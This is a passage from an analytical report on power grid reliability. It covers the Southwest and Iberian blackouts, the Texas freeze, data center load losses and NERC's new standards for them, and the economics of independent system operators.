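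The West already had a reliability coordinator covering a wide area, the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC). WECC was also the regional body that enforced NERC's standards, so it was responsible for policing rules that it had to follow itself. It later agreed to a $16 million settlement over the blackout, and California's ISO agreed to one of $6 million. The $3.25 million penalty for Arizona Public Service arose from the same event. A separate organization took over WECC's work as coordinator.

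According to WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response*, the report made 27 recommendations. Several led to changes in the standards that FERC approved in November 2015, along with the current rule on operating instructions. Transmission operators must now assess the state of their system at least every 30 minutes. They must also obtain the data they need on equipment outside their area, and other companies must supply it. A later standard requires reliability coordinators to review automatic protection schemes like San Diego's before companies put them into service. The main operating rules took effect in 2017, more than five years after the blackout.

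### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

Spain's system operator, Red Eléctrica, owns nearly all the high-voltage lines it operates, so it resembles a transco more than an American ISO, which operates lines that other companies own. A separate company runs the day-ahead electricity market. Red Eléctrica checks the resulting schedule and can order more plants to start if the grid needs them, but it still depends on other companies' generators.

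Shortly after 12:30 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. Digital Substation (2026), a trade site, puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. The cascade took about 90 seconds, and restoring the grid took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts from grid operators, regional coordination centers and regulators. Two experts from operators outside the affected area chaired it. The panel found no single cause. ENTSO-E (2026) lists oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, differences in how plants regulated voltage, rapid drops in plants' output, and generators that disconnected.

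Voltage rose too high in Spain, whereas in Ohio it had been too low. Heavily loaded lines consume reactive power, while lightly loaded ones produce it, which pushes voltage up. Generators can lower voltage by absorbing reactive power. If voltage still climbs too far, protective equipment disconnects generators to prevent damage. Any reactive power they were absorbing then stays on the grid, so voltage rises further and more generators disconnect. Load shedding, which Ohio had needed, can make this worse because it leaves the lines even more lightly loaded.

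In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the Spanish grid twice began to oscillate. Red Eléctrica calmed the oscillations by connecting more lines and reducing exports, among other measures, but these steps also tended to raise voltage.

### What Red Eléctrica asked for and what it got

Spain's rules required large conventional plants to vary their reactive power to keep voltage within a set range, while most wind and solar plants only had to keep a fixed ratio between reactive and ordinary power. Suppose a solar plant produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If its owner cuts output to 50 MW, perhaps because the price has dropped, the plant will absorb only 10 units. That reduction raises the voltage, even though the plant has followed its rules.

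Red Eléctrica therefore relied on conventional plants to control voltage. A Spanish government report of June 2025 found that Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten of them for April 28. One became unavailable the evening before, and Red Eléctrica didn't replace it for the middle of the day. The report also found that several of the remaining plants absorbed less reactive power than required, and that some generators disconnected before voltage reached the level at which the rules allowed them to.

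Each side has stressed the other's part in the blackout. In June 2026 Marina Serrano, the president of Aelec, which represents the large utilities, said that Red Eléctrica had run the grid that day with less conventional generation than on any other day of the year, and accused it of ignoring repeated warnings about voltage, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). Red Eléctrica denied wrongdoing after the panel's final report came out, PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* notes. In September 2026 one of its directors still maintained that it had met its obligations, Europa Press' *Red Eléctrica dice que cumplió sus obligaciones el día del apagón* (2026) reports.

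Critics of Spain's energy policy blamed the blackout on the country's heavy use of wind and solar power. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, rejected this and said the problem was voltage control. The two explanations overlap, because the rules didn't require most wind and solar plants to control voltage actively, though many of them had equipment that could have done so.

The utilities and Red Eléctrica may both be partly right. If nine plants are controlling voltage and two fall short, the operator has much less margin than if it had started fifteen. But running extra plants costs money, and an operator can reasonably assume that generators will meet their obligations. How much margin it should have kept depends on what it knew about their past performance, so the earlier warnings matter. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) can't settle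 who should pay, because its stated purpose is technical analysis and learning, and because Red Eléctrica had a member on the panel.

In November 2026 the oil company Repsol sued the utilities Iberdrola, Endesa and Naturgy for €120 million over the 2025 blackout, according to Euronews' *Repsol demanda a Iberdrola, Endesa y Naturgy por el apagón de 2025* (2026).

Reform began sooner. Red Eléctrica started to schedule more conventional plants after the blackout, and in June 2025 Spain's regulator, the CNMC, approved rules that allow wind and solar plants to control voltage actively. Restoration has received less attention. In October 2026 the CNMC criticized how Red Eléctrica coordinated it and called for tighter control over the power stations that have to restart the grid. It also warned that nobody had ever fully tested the process, according to González's *Spain's competition regulator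 denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (2026). The same month the European Commission opened proceedings against Spain for not producing the updated blackout plan that was due in January. RTVE's *Bruselas abre expediente a España por no actualizar su plan de respuesta* (2026) says that Spain had two months to respond.

### Sight, authority and compliance

The three coordinators differed in what they could see and what they could order.

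| | What the coordinator could see | What it could order | Whether others did as required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2003 | MISO received data from FirstEnergy, but its analysis tools were out of use for most of the afternoon | NERC's policy expected MISO to direct FirstEnergy, but FirstEnergy hadn't signed MISO's agreement | FirstEnergy broke several voluntary rules; MISO never ordered it to shed load |
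| Southwest, 2011 | WECC and the local operators lacked a full view across company boundaries | WECC could give binding orders, but had 11 minutes | Companies hadn't done the studies that would have revealed the danger |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Red Eléctrica could see the oscillations and high voltage on its own grid | It could start conventional plants, but the rules didn't let it use most wind and solar plants to control voltage | Disputed; the Spanish government found that several plants fell short |

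None of these blackouts began because a company openly refused an emergency order. In 2003 and 2011, heavier penalties for disobedience would have made little difference, because the coordinators didn't understand the danger in time to give the right order. Penalties matter more in the Spanish case, because a plant's duty to absorb reactive power applies all day, and a shortfall may do no visible harm until the grid is already under strain.

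The time available to respond also shrank, from an hour in Ohio to 11 minutes in the Southwest and about 90 seconds in Spain. One clear telephone call might have been enough in Ohio. Nobody could have arranged a response in Spain once the cascade had begun, so the outcome depended on which plants were already running and how their owners had set them up.

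## What happens when a critical firm is outside the coordinator's authority?

Owners' preparations also mattered in February 2021, when an arctic front froze power plants and gas wells across Texas. The state's main system operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), could order companies to shed load. But it couldn't make plant owners protect their equipment against cold, and it had no authority over their gas suppliers. Large data centers were outside the reliability rules too, and by 2024 groups of them were disconnecting from the grid in Virginia without warning.

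### The Texas freeze

ERCOT had about a week's notice from forecasts, and on February 8 it told companies to prepare for severe cold. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) describes what followed. Demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW at 8 p.m. on February 14, and late that night plants began to fail in large numbers. ERCOT declared a level 1 emergency at 12:15 a.m. and called on customers who had agreed to use less power. At 1:20 it ordered 1,000 MW of load shedding, and soon another 1,000 MW, but frequency kept falling. It stayed dangerously low for more than four minutes before operators raised it. If it had stayed that low for nine minutes, relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid.

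ERCOT's power cuts reached 20,000 MW by 7 p.m. on February 15 and lasted nearly three days. SPP and the Midcontinent ISO shed another 3,418 MW combined at their peaks. Together, these cuts were the largest controlled load shedding in US history. SPP and the Midcontinent ISO could import power from the east, where the weather was milder, and the flow into the Midcontinent ISO peaked at nearly 13,000 MW, but ERCOT's links to other grids could carry little more than 1,000 MW.

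More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for four days. Utilities had trouble rotating the outages between neighborhoods when they had to cut so much power at once. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

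Unlike MISO in 2003, ERCOT recognized the danger and ordered load shedding in time to save the grid. But it could not bring frozen plants back into service by ordering them to run, and for more than two days an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable, equal to nearly half the record winter demand.

### Why the plants failed

FERC and NERC counted 4,124 outages, reductions in output and failed starts at 1,045 generating units in Texas and nearby states. Frozen equipment caused 44.2 percent of these incidents. Fuel problems caused 31.4 percent, mostly because plants couldn't get enough natural gas. Mechanical and electrical faults caused another 21 percent and became more common as the temperature fell.

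Gas plants made up 58 percent of the affected units and wind farms 27 percent, although some politicians blamed frozen wind turbines. These are shares of the number of units, not of the power they failed to deliver.

In 81 percent of the cases where plants froze, the air was warmer than the lowest temperature their owners had said they were designed to withstand. FERC and NERC suggest that the owners' figures may not have allowed for wind, which cools equipment faster. An operator that relied on those figures would have overestimated its supply.

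Texas had counted on high prices to reward owners who kept their plants running. The wholesale price could rise to $9,000 per MWh, and it stayed near that ceiling for about four days. A 500 MW plant that sold its full output at that price for 48 hours would have taken in $216 million. But an owner had to pay for heaters and insulation years before a freeze that might never come, and a well-protected plant could still run out of gas.

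Regulators had relied on advice to get plants ready for winter. FERC and NERC staff recommended winter preparations after a freeze in 2011 forced load shedding in Texas, and again after a near miss in 2018. When another freeze hit in 2021, 26 of the affected units in ERCOT's area and 49 in SPP's still had no winter plan.

### How power cuts reduced the gas supply

Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half from its January average. Wells had begun to freeze around February 7, and some producers closed wells to protect their equipment.

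Load shedding then made the shortage worse. Many gas wells, processing plants and pipeline compressors need electricity, and FERC and NERC found that the cuts had disconnected gas facilities that power plants depended on. Suppose an operator sheds 100 MW of load, including 5 MW of compressors that deliver gas to a 200 MW plant. The plant stops, so the operator has reduced demand by 100 MW and supply by 200 MW. It has to shed more load, which may disconnect more gas equipment.

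A utility can break this loop by keeping power on to the compressors, but only if it knows which circuits serve them. Many gas companies in Texas had never told their utility that their sites were critical. Gas production had started to fall a week before ERCOT first ordered utilities to shed load, so the loop didn't start the shortage.

Contracts also left some plants without fuel. Pipeline companies build mainly for customers who pay to reserve capacity, while many power plants buy gas or pipeline space on terms that let the supplier interrupt delivery. A plant that reserves capacity must pay for it all year, which puts it at a disadvantage against rivals that don't. The operator depends on these contracts in an emergency but isn't a party to them.

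### What is now binding, and for whom

NERC's standards now require power plants to prepare for cold. The first such rule, which took effect in April 2023, made owners keep a winter plan and inspect their freeze protection every year. FERC and NERC had pointed out before it took effect that the rule didn't require owners to install any particular protection.

A newer standard, EOP-012, has gone further since October 2024. Owners must protect their plants well enough to run at a local "extreme cold weather temperature" or draw up a plan to correct the shortfall, unless they can show that an accepted constraint prevents it. NERC defines that temperature as the one that only 0.2 percent of winter hours since 2000 have fallen below. That is about four hours in an average winter, but these hours come mostly in a few severe freezes. A plant could therefore meet the standard and still fail on the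 worst night of a freeze like the one in 2021.

No equivalent federal rule applies to gas suppliers. Section 215 covers only the power system, so NERC can't write standards for gas wells. FERC regulates interstate pipelines, mainly their rates, services and construction, but not the production sites where the 2021 shortage began. After a storm in December 2022 again reduced gas supplies, staff at FERC and NERC urged lawmakers to create reliability rules for gas suppliers.

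Texas has partly filled this regulatory gap for its own gas producers. Under a 2021 state law, the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, requires critical gas facilities to prepare for cold and can fine those that don't. ERCOT has no power to enforce those rules, and they don't apply to wells in other states.

Federal regulators have meanwhile imposed requirements on the companies they can regulate. Power plants must tell operators about expected fuel problems in cold weather, and NERC's current emergency standard requires load-shedding plans to identify critical gas facilities and give them priority. An operator may now learn in advance that a plant's gas supply is doubtful, but it still can't order the gas company to do anything about it.

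### How one fault can disconnect many data centers

A short circuit on a transmission line lowers the voltage across the surrounding area until circuit breakers isolate the line, usually within a tenth of a second. Computers can crash in that time, so data centers protect them with batteries and backup generators. According to a designer of these systems writing in POWER Magazine, a switch moves the computers to battery power within a fraction of one alternating-current cycle. The generators then receive a signal to start. The computing continues without interruption, but the grid suddenly loses a large customer.

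After one dip, a data center can return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. But some systems count the dips and stay on backup power after the third in a short period. Bauer (2025) calls this logic "3 strikes you're out" in a NERC presentation, *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*.

The logic conflicts with a common practice on transmission lines. Many faults, such as those from lightning, disappear within moments, so automatic equipment soon reconnects the line to test it. If the fault is still there, each attempt causes another voltage dip. Each design is sensible on its own, but together they can cause the loss of every nearby data center with similar settings after a fault on just one line.

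Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers. On July 10, 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line there set off six successive faults and the loss of about 1,500 MW of demand. Frequency briefly rose to 60.047 hertz, according to *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. A sudden loss of demand also raises voltage, because the lines carry less power. Operators hadn't anticipated such a loss. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains that planners had prepared for losing large power plants, not for losing that much demand at once.

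NERC warned in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that large losses of demand of this kind could follow even when circuit breakers cleared a fault normally. Most of the lost demand took hours to return, according to Steptoe, a law firm that advises data center companies.

### The larger event of July 2026

A similar event in February 2025 also disconnected about 1,500 MW. The next one, more than twice as large, began at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when a wire came loose from its fitting on a 230-kilovolt line belonging to Dominion Energy, the utility in northern Virginia. Early reports put the lost demand at just over 3,000 MW, and PJM later raised the figure to about 3,800 MW, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors.

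Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presented PJM's data together with Dominion's preliminary timeline. The breakers worked as designed and cleared each fault in two or three cycles, or at most a twentieth of a second. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line. About 24 seconds after the first fault, and three seconds after one of these attempts, data centers with a combined demand of 2,970 MW switched to backup power. A second group, using 1,099 MW, followed about a minute later. (These preliminary figures add up to slightly more than the estimated total.)

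PJM attributes the second wave to high voltage caused by the first. The cascade in Spain had spread in a similar way. In Virginia, the last attempt to reconnect the line came only ten seconds before the second wave, so another voltage dip may also have contributed.

PJM's area control error jumped from −246 MW to 3,928 MW, and frequency reached 60.092 hertz. Dispatchers told power plants to reduce output and brought the error back within its limit in nine minutes. NERC allows 30. Operators and automatic equipment lowered the voltage, and the data centers returned within half an hour. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

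The grid therefore coped with both events that NERC and PJM have described in most detail. The fear is that a larger loss would start a cascade. *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* (Behr, 2026) reports that NERC had warned before the July event that a similar incident in a cluster of very large data centers would create an unacceptable risk of widespread outages. That is a forecast, but the losses have quickly grown larger. A loss of 3,800 MW would also be harder to absorb on a mild night, when demand is lower and fewer running plants could reduce their output.

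These events also expose a weakness in how operators apply the N-1 criterion. In contingency analysis, operators normally assume that demand stays the same when a line or plant fails, but in Virginia the failure of a single line removed thousands of megawatts of demand. To predict that, an operator would have had to know how each data center had set its backup systems, and the owners had no general duty to provide this information.

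When an AI model is being trained, tens of thousands of chips can finish one phase of work at the same moment. Behr reports that a large site's demand may then drop by 300 MW within moments and rise again just as fast. Repeated swings could cause oscillations that damage turbine shafts in nearby power plants. Julia Matevosyan, chief engineer of the Energy Systems Integration Group, a nonprofit research association, told Behr that nobody understands well how much the shafts can take.

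### Bringing data centers under the rules

NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024, a month after the first big loss in Virginia. In March 2025 its staff were still asking whether large loads should have to register. Until then NERC had regulated the companies that run the power system, not their customers, so it had no direct way to instruct a data center.

NERC could instruct the companies that served the data centers. It issued an alert about large loads in September 2025, and its April 2026 update said the replies suggested widespread difficulties in connecting these loads reliably (NERC, 2026). NERC's stronger *Level 3 Alert* (2026), issued on May 4, called for specific changes in how companies model, study, monitor and protect the grid where computing loads connect. Companies already registered with NERC had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and report on their progress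 by August 3, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). The data centers themselves did not have to respond to NERC.

Meanwhile, NERC had begun to write rules for the data centers. Its standards committee authorized the project on March 18, 2026, and on April 1 NERC published draft criteria for registering "computational load entities". According to Steptoe, the criteria would have covered sites that connected at 60 kilovolts or more and had a total demand of at least 20 MW, including at least 1 MW of computing equipment.

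FERC made NERC's plan mandatory on July 16, six days before the largest disconnection. In *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), FERC ordered NERC to submit initial standards by December 31, saying the risk called for "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". It expected the registration rules by the same date and required a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027.

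Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026) describes how NERC replaced the single category on August 19 with two, one for a site's owner and one for its operator. NERC also raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kilovolts, which may leave a gap. Ten separately owned 40 MW sites near one another could use the same settings and disconnect together, removing 400 MW of load, and none would have to register.

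The new standards passed their final ballot in October. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, noted that they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, and PJM submitted a separate one. As of early December 2026, no data center was bound by NERC's new standards.

### What the first standards leave out

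NERC's *Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) lists three new standards. One covers connection studies and modeling data, another covers operating data and communications, and the third covers protective equipment and the recording of disturbances. The project also lists changes to two existing standards on connecting facilities to the grid.

The first phase sets no minimum for ride-through, the ability to stay connected through a brief change in voltage or frequency. An operator could therefore learn that a data center will disconnect after three dips, but NERC's standards wouldn't require the owner to change the setting. A NERC working group has drafted a minimum, and Wharton expects it to become part of a standard in 2027. Utility Dive's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026) reports that David Souder, who directs system operations at PJM, argued that such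 requirements need to be in place before the data centers connect. Changing equipment later is harder, and data centers are being built before the rules are finished.

Texas has moved sooner, for reasons of its own. *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* mentions 26 events there between January 2023 and September 2025 involving large electronic loads. Cryptocurrency mines could lose between 17 and 95 percent of their demand within milliseconds of a fault. Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, wrote in November that the first facilities built to the state's own standard were about to open. Cooper presents them as proof that firm rules needn't slow development, but his company, ON.energy, sells equipment to this market, and the sites have not yet experienced a serious fault.

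### Objections from data centers and utilities

In March 2026 the Data Center Coalition, which represents the largest AI technology companies and data center developers, declined to say whether it supported mandatory standards. Its vice president for energy, Aaron Tinjum, told Behr that earlier incidents had led companies to share more technical information, which had helped prevent new ones. The July 2026 event weakened that argument.

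Tinjum also asked NERC to base its requirements on complete evidence and on what data center equipment can do. This is reasonable, since a rule that exposed sensitive computers to extreme voltages could damage them. But the owners have much of the evidence, and NERC complained that they often didn't share it.

Dion Harris, a senior director at the chip designer Nvidia, told Behr that the company's newer chip systems already smooth out the sudden changes in demand during AI training. That would help with oscillations, but it wouldn't stop a backup system from disconnecting a site after a fault.

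Steptoe warns data center companies about the cost of compliance and the risk of penalties. It calculates that a company whose violation caused a loss like the one in July 2024 could face a $17.5 million penalty under FERC's guidelines, though a good compliance program could cut that by half or more.

Without a rule, an owner has little reason to stay connected, because the risk that disconnecting poses to the wider grid falls mostly on other people. Suppose backup power costs $300 per MWh more than grid power. Half an hour on backup would cost a 100 MW site an extra $15,000, which is small compared with the cost of damaged chips or interrupted work.

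Utilities want the data centers to take more of the responsibility. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, told Behr that data centers should face requirements similar to those for generators and other major users of the grid. Its members have an interest in this because they otherwise have to manage risks from equipment they neither own nor control. According to Steptoe, NERC's working group also wanted the new entities to coordinate with operators in real time, train their staff and comply with operating instructions.

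### Electrical behavior, not computing

The rules concern how a site behaves as an electrical load. Snell & Wilmer's *FERC Moves to Bring Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* lists protection settings, backup systems, power electronics and controls among the things that may affect compliance. NERC's draft definition of a computing site mentions AI training only as one example, alongside cryptocurrency mining and ordinary software. Two sites with the same equipment and the same pattern of demand would have the same duties, whatever their computers were doing.

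The rules therefore don't cover which model a data center is training, who is using it or whether it is dangerous. An operator can cut power to a site to protect the grid, but NERC's authority over reliability doesn't give it a basis for judging the computing. The computing might continue even without grid power, because the site would switch to its own generators.

NERC took about 28 months after the July 2024 loss to put a proposal before FERC, and a binding ride-through standard will take at least three years from that loss. In the meantime, the largest disconnection more than doubled in size. That timeline is still short for the industry. Solar plants in California disconnected during a wildfire in 2016, and the resulting national ride-through standard took effect ten years later. A standard requiring actual freeze protection at power plants came more than 13 years after the 2011 freeze.

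NERC could move faster on data centers partly because it didn't need a new law. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2026) points out that section 215 already covers "all users" of the high-voltage grid, although FERC may never before have considered applying reliability standards directly to a class of customers. FERC and NERC have no such authority over gas wells, so a federal reliability standard for wells would need an act of Congress.

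## Do independent operators perform better than integrated utilities?

Joskow expected competition to make the everyday running of plants slightly worse. Economists have since measured production costs, and his forecast looks wrong on that point. Reliability is much harder to judge because the failures that matter most are so rare.

### Sixty control areas change their method

Between 1999 and 2012, 60 control areas stopped letting the local utility choose which plants to run and began using a system operator's auction. Each area switched overnight. The share of US generating capacity in such markets rose from 10 percent to about 60 percent, according to the American Economic Association's *Market failures vs. regulatory shortcomings* (2022).

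The areas switched at different times, so those that had not yet switched could serve as a comparison group. *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation* (Cicala 2022) compared changes in production costs in the two groups. If costs fell by 8 percent in areas that had switched and by 3 percent elsewhere, this method would attribute the difference of 5 percentage points to the market. It assumes that costs in both groups would have changed at the same rate without the switch.

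Cicala used hourly data on demand and on the cost, capacity and output of generators to separate two sources of savings. The first is using fewer uneconomical units. If a utility produces 100 MW at a plant that costs $50 per MWh while its own $25 plant has 100 MW to spare, it wastes $2,500 an hour, unless a line limit requires this. The second is gains from trade. If the utility runs its own plants in order of cost but still needs the $50 plant for its last 200 MW, while a neighbor has 200 MW to spare at $20, buying the neighbor's power would save $6,000 an hour.

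Markets reduced the cost of using uneconomical units by 16 percent and increased the gains from trade by 55 percent. Together these changes lowered production costs by about 5 percent, or $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Cicala (2017), an earlier version of the paper, also found savings of $3 billion a year but with a 20 percent change in each category, so the total is more certain than the split between the two.

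The earlier version also found that the largest gains came in temperate months. In extreme weather, an operator needs nearly every plant it has, so it has less to gain from choosing well among them.

Cicala cautions that the estimate averages very different cases. Some areas had belonged to power pools and others had relied on private deals, and the new markets had different rules. The study also doesn't measure the effect of breaking up utilities, since a utility can hand dispatch to an operator and still own its plants. The savings support dispatching plants across a wide region, whoever owns them. They don't contradict the estimates that common ownership of plants and lines saves money, because those estimates include other costs.

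### The day the Midwest joined PJM

On October 1, 2004, 19 Midwestern firms joined PJM, seven of them subsidiaries of American Electric Power (AEP). Until then they had traded with PJM's members through private deals. Mansur and White (2008), in *Market Organization and Efficiency in Electricity Markets*, used the expansion as a natural experiment, because the firms, plants and lines stayed the same and only the trading rules changed.

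To explain what private trading misses, they use a triangle of lines like the one joining towns A, B and C in the first section. Power costs $5 per MWh to produce at A, $15 at B and $16 at C, and the line between A and C can carry only 100 MW. B wants to replace 900 MW of its own output with cheaper power from A. But a third of the power A sends to B flows through C, so the line between A and C is full once A sends 300 MW. Trading those 300 MW saves $3,000 an hour.

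B can save more by also buying 300 MW from C, even though C's power costs $1 more than B's own. A third of C's power reaches B through A, and this flow cancels the 100 MW going the other way. A can then send another 300 MW. B saves $10 on each of the 600 MW from A and loses $1 on each of the 300 MW from C, for a total saving of $5,700 an hour.

In a real network with thousands of locations, B would have trouble finding this trade. It would need to know what other companies were producing, which they keep private, and it would risk being left with C's expensive power if the deal with A fell through. An operator that collects everyone's offers finds such combinations in its ordinary dispatch calculation.

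Private trading also gave line capacity to whoever asked first. In another of Mansur and White's examples, a small deal that gains $2 per MWh takes most of a line's capacity. A later deal that gains $10 per MWh, and needs very little of that line for each megawatt it delivers, has to shrink from 1,200 MW to 400 MW. Together the two deals gain $4,160 an hour, but dividing the line better would have raised that to $12,053.

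Power flowing east from the Midwest nearly tripled in 2004, from 35,000 to 105,000 MWh a day. In the study's data, the six largest generating units that joined PJM produced 22 percent more in off-peak hours, whereas their output had barely changed over the same months a year earlier. The off-peak price gap between central Ohio and western Pennsylvania fell from $10.39 to $3.90 per MWh. Mansur and White calculate that changes in fuel costs, weather and demand might explain about a quarter of the off-peak convergence and almost none of the peak convergence.

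The change added an estimated $162 million to $181 million a year to the gains from trade, which had been about $135 million. These figures come from a model of how plants' costs rise with output, so they are less certain than the change in flows, which the operator recorded directly. They also cover only the first year.

### What the operator costs

Mansur and White put the one-time cost of the expansion at about $40 million, including $18 million for PJM and $17 million for AEP. An operator also has to pay for staff, software and control rooms every year, and PJM charges roughly half a dollar per MWh to cover them. If fuel and other running costs are $30 per MWh, a 5 percent saving is $1.50 per MWh, about three times the charge.

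The margin is thinner for a small operator because it needs much of the same software and expertise as a large one. New England's operator serves about a seventh of PJM's demand, and its costs are roughly $2 per MWh or more. At $30 per MWh, a 5 percent saving would be $1.50, which would not cover them. But the comparison is a little unfair to operators, because part of the charge pays for planning and reliability work that utilities would otherwise have to do themselves.

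### Did customers get the savings?

The economist John Kwoka reviewed the early restructuring studies in 2006 and concluded that they offered no reliable evidence that consumers were better off. Many did not separate the effect of restructuring from changes in fuel prices or from the temporary price freezes that states had imposed. He wrote the review for the American Public Power Association, whose members are publicly owned utilities and have often criticized restructured markets, but the flaws he described were real.

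The two later studies avoid many of these flaws because they account for fuel costs and use areas or years without a change for comparison. They still don't show that consumers gained, since both measure the cost of producing power, and a producer whose costs fall can keep the savings as profit.

Prices after PJM's expansion show how the benefits could be uneven. Off-peak prices rose by 62 percent in central Ohio and 15 percent in western Pennsylvania. Rising fuel costs explain part of both increases, but the expansion also made it easier for Ohio's generators to sell to the East, so wholesale buyers in Ohio had to compete with eastern buyers.

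Lave, Apt and Blumsack say in *Rethinking Electricity Deregulation* that California's failed experiment cost more than $50 billion. That is at least ten years of the national savings that Cicala estimated. They argue that copying even a good operator like PJM would not prevent such problems, and that the cost of solving each one might make full deregulation unattractive.

The two sums measure different things. Much of California's loss was money that customers paid to sellers through very high prices, which a study of production costs leaves out. Customers still lost that money, so a full account would have to include both sums. The objection is strongest where generators charge market prices, and weaker where an operator dispatches plants that still belong to utilities with state-regulated prices.

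### What audits and metrics can show

In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that FERC had not measured whether RTOs were producing the benefits it expected. The office recommended standard performance measures. FERC then developed common metrics and collected them from system operators and from some volunteer utilities outside the operators' regions.

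The metrics include the accuracy of demand forecasts and the number of violations of NERC's standards. They can show whether one operator's forecasts are improving from year to year, but they are much less useful for comparing an operator with a utility. A company that checks its own work carefully may report more violations than a careless one, and demand is harder to predict in some climates than in others. Utilities with poor results could also decline to take part.

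Abel and colleagues' early assessment for Congress in 2005 relied more on individual cases, such as the California ISO's lack of control over plant repairs. That case shows how separation can weaken coordination, but not how often it does.

### Why blackout counts don't settle it

A more direct test would be to count blackouts. *Large Blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) uses NERC's records from 1984 to 2006, a period that includes the creation of the first ISOs. It counts a blackout as large if it cut off at least 300 MW or 50,000 customers. To allow for growth in demand, it scales every blackout to the year 2000, so a loss of 300 MW in 1984 counts as 498 MW.

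Large blackouts did not become rarer, even excluding those caused by hurricanes, ice storms and other natural disasters. The number affecting at least 50,000 customers rose from a median of 11.5 a year before 1998 to 23.5 afterward. But much of the increase was in the smaller of these blackouts, which utilities may have started to report more often.

The records have other gaps. Reporting to NERC was largely voluntary until 2007, and almost all the records for 1998 are missing. Some reports gave the megawatts lost but not the number of customers, or the reverse, so Hines and colleagues estimated one from the other. The records cover only about 4 percent of the interruptions customers experience, since most begin on local distribution lines, which system operators don't run.

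The study did not compare ISOs with integrated utilities, and its national trend covers both. A regional comparison would have to account for weather. Hurricanes and tropical storms are a major cause of blackouts in the Southeast, where integrated utilities still run most of the grid, but not in the Northeast, where ISOs do.

Even with perfect records, a single large blackout can dominate the average blackout size. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, found that large blackouts are rarer than small ones, but not by enough to make them negligible. In the Western Interconnection, when the size threshold doubles, roughly half as many blackouts exceed it. Five blackouts of 200 MW average 200 MW, but if one of them were 30,000 MW instead, the average would be 6,160 MW.

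Carreras and colleagues used the western data to simulate thousands of years of blackouts. The average blackout size in a single year was within 500 MW of the long-run average only 15 percent of the time. A ten-year average was that close only slightly more than half the time.

The biggest blackouts are too rare for counts of them alone to help much in comparing operators. In the western data, a blackout larger than 10,000 MW happens about once every 11 years. If a new operator halved that rate and these blackouts occurred at random, its region would still have a 60 percent chance of at least one in the first 20 years. A similar region that had changed nothing would have a 16 percent chance of none. Anyone who compared the two records could wrongly conclude that the reform had failed.

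Newer data have been hard to get, partly because researchers' access to information has changed. A lecture at Texas A&M University (2025) still presented the 1984–2006 figures, while calling them dated.

### The storm of December 2022

A storm that hits operators and integrated utilities at the same time allows a better comparison. Winter Storm Elliott covered most of the eastern United States just before Christmas 2022. At the worst point, unplanned failures during the storm had made 90,500 MW of generation unavailable, according to FERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023). Companies shed more than 5,400 MW of load, the most in the history of the Eastern Interconnection.

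A table in FERC's *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023) lists how much power each company cut and the total duration of its cuts over the whole storm.

| Organization | Type | Load shed at the worst point | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) | Federal utility with its own plants and lines | 3,000 MW | Nearly 8 hours |
| Duke Energy's two areas in the Carolinas | Integrated utility | Over 1,900 MW | About 3 hours |
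| Louisville Gas and Electric and Kentucky Utilities (LG&E/KU) | Integrated utility | Over 300 MW | About 4 hours |
| Dominion Energy South Carolina | Integrated utility | 94 MW | 9 minutes |
| Santee Cooper | State-owned integrated utility | 86 MW | 17 minutes |
| Southern Company | Integrated utility | None | – |
| PJM | System operator | None | – |
| Midcontinent ISO | System operator | None | – |

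SPP and New England's ISO also avoided shedding load to cover a power shortage, though local companies in SPP's region briefly cut 29 MW because of a voltage problem. New York's ISO didn't even declare an energy emergency. At first glance, the operators clearly did better.

But their plants were not more reliable. PJM had a forced outage rate of 24 percent, worse than the 22 percent in a severe cold spell in 2014. ScottMadden, a consultancy, puts its losses at nearly 46,000 MW. When TVA first ordered load shedding, at 10:31 a.m. on December 23, it had lost more than 6,000 MW since midnight, about a fifth of its peak demand. PJM's outage rate and TVA's fraction have different bases, but comparing them gives no sign that PJM's generators had prepared better for the cold.

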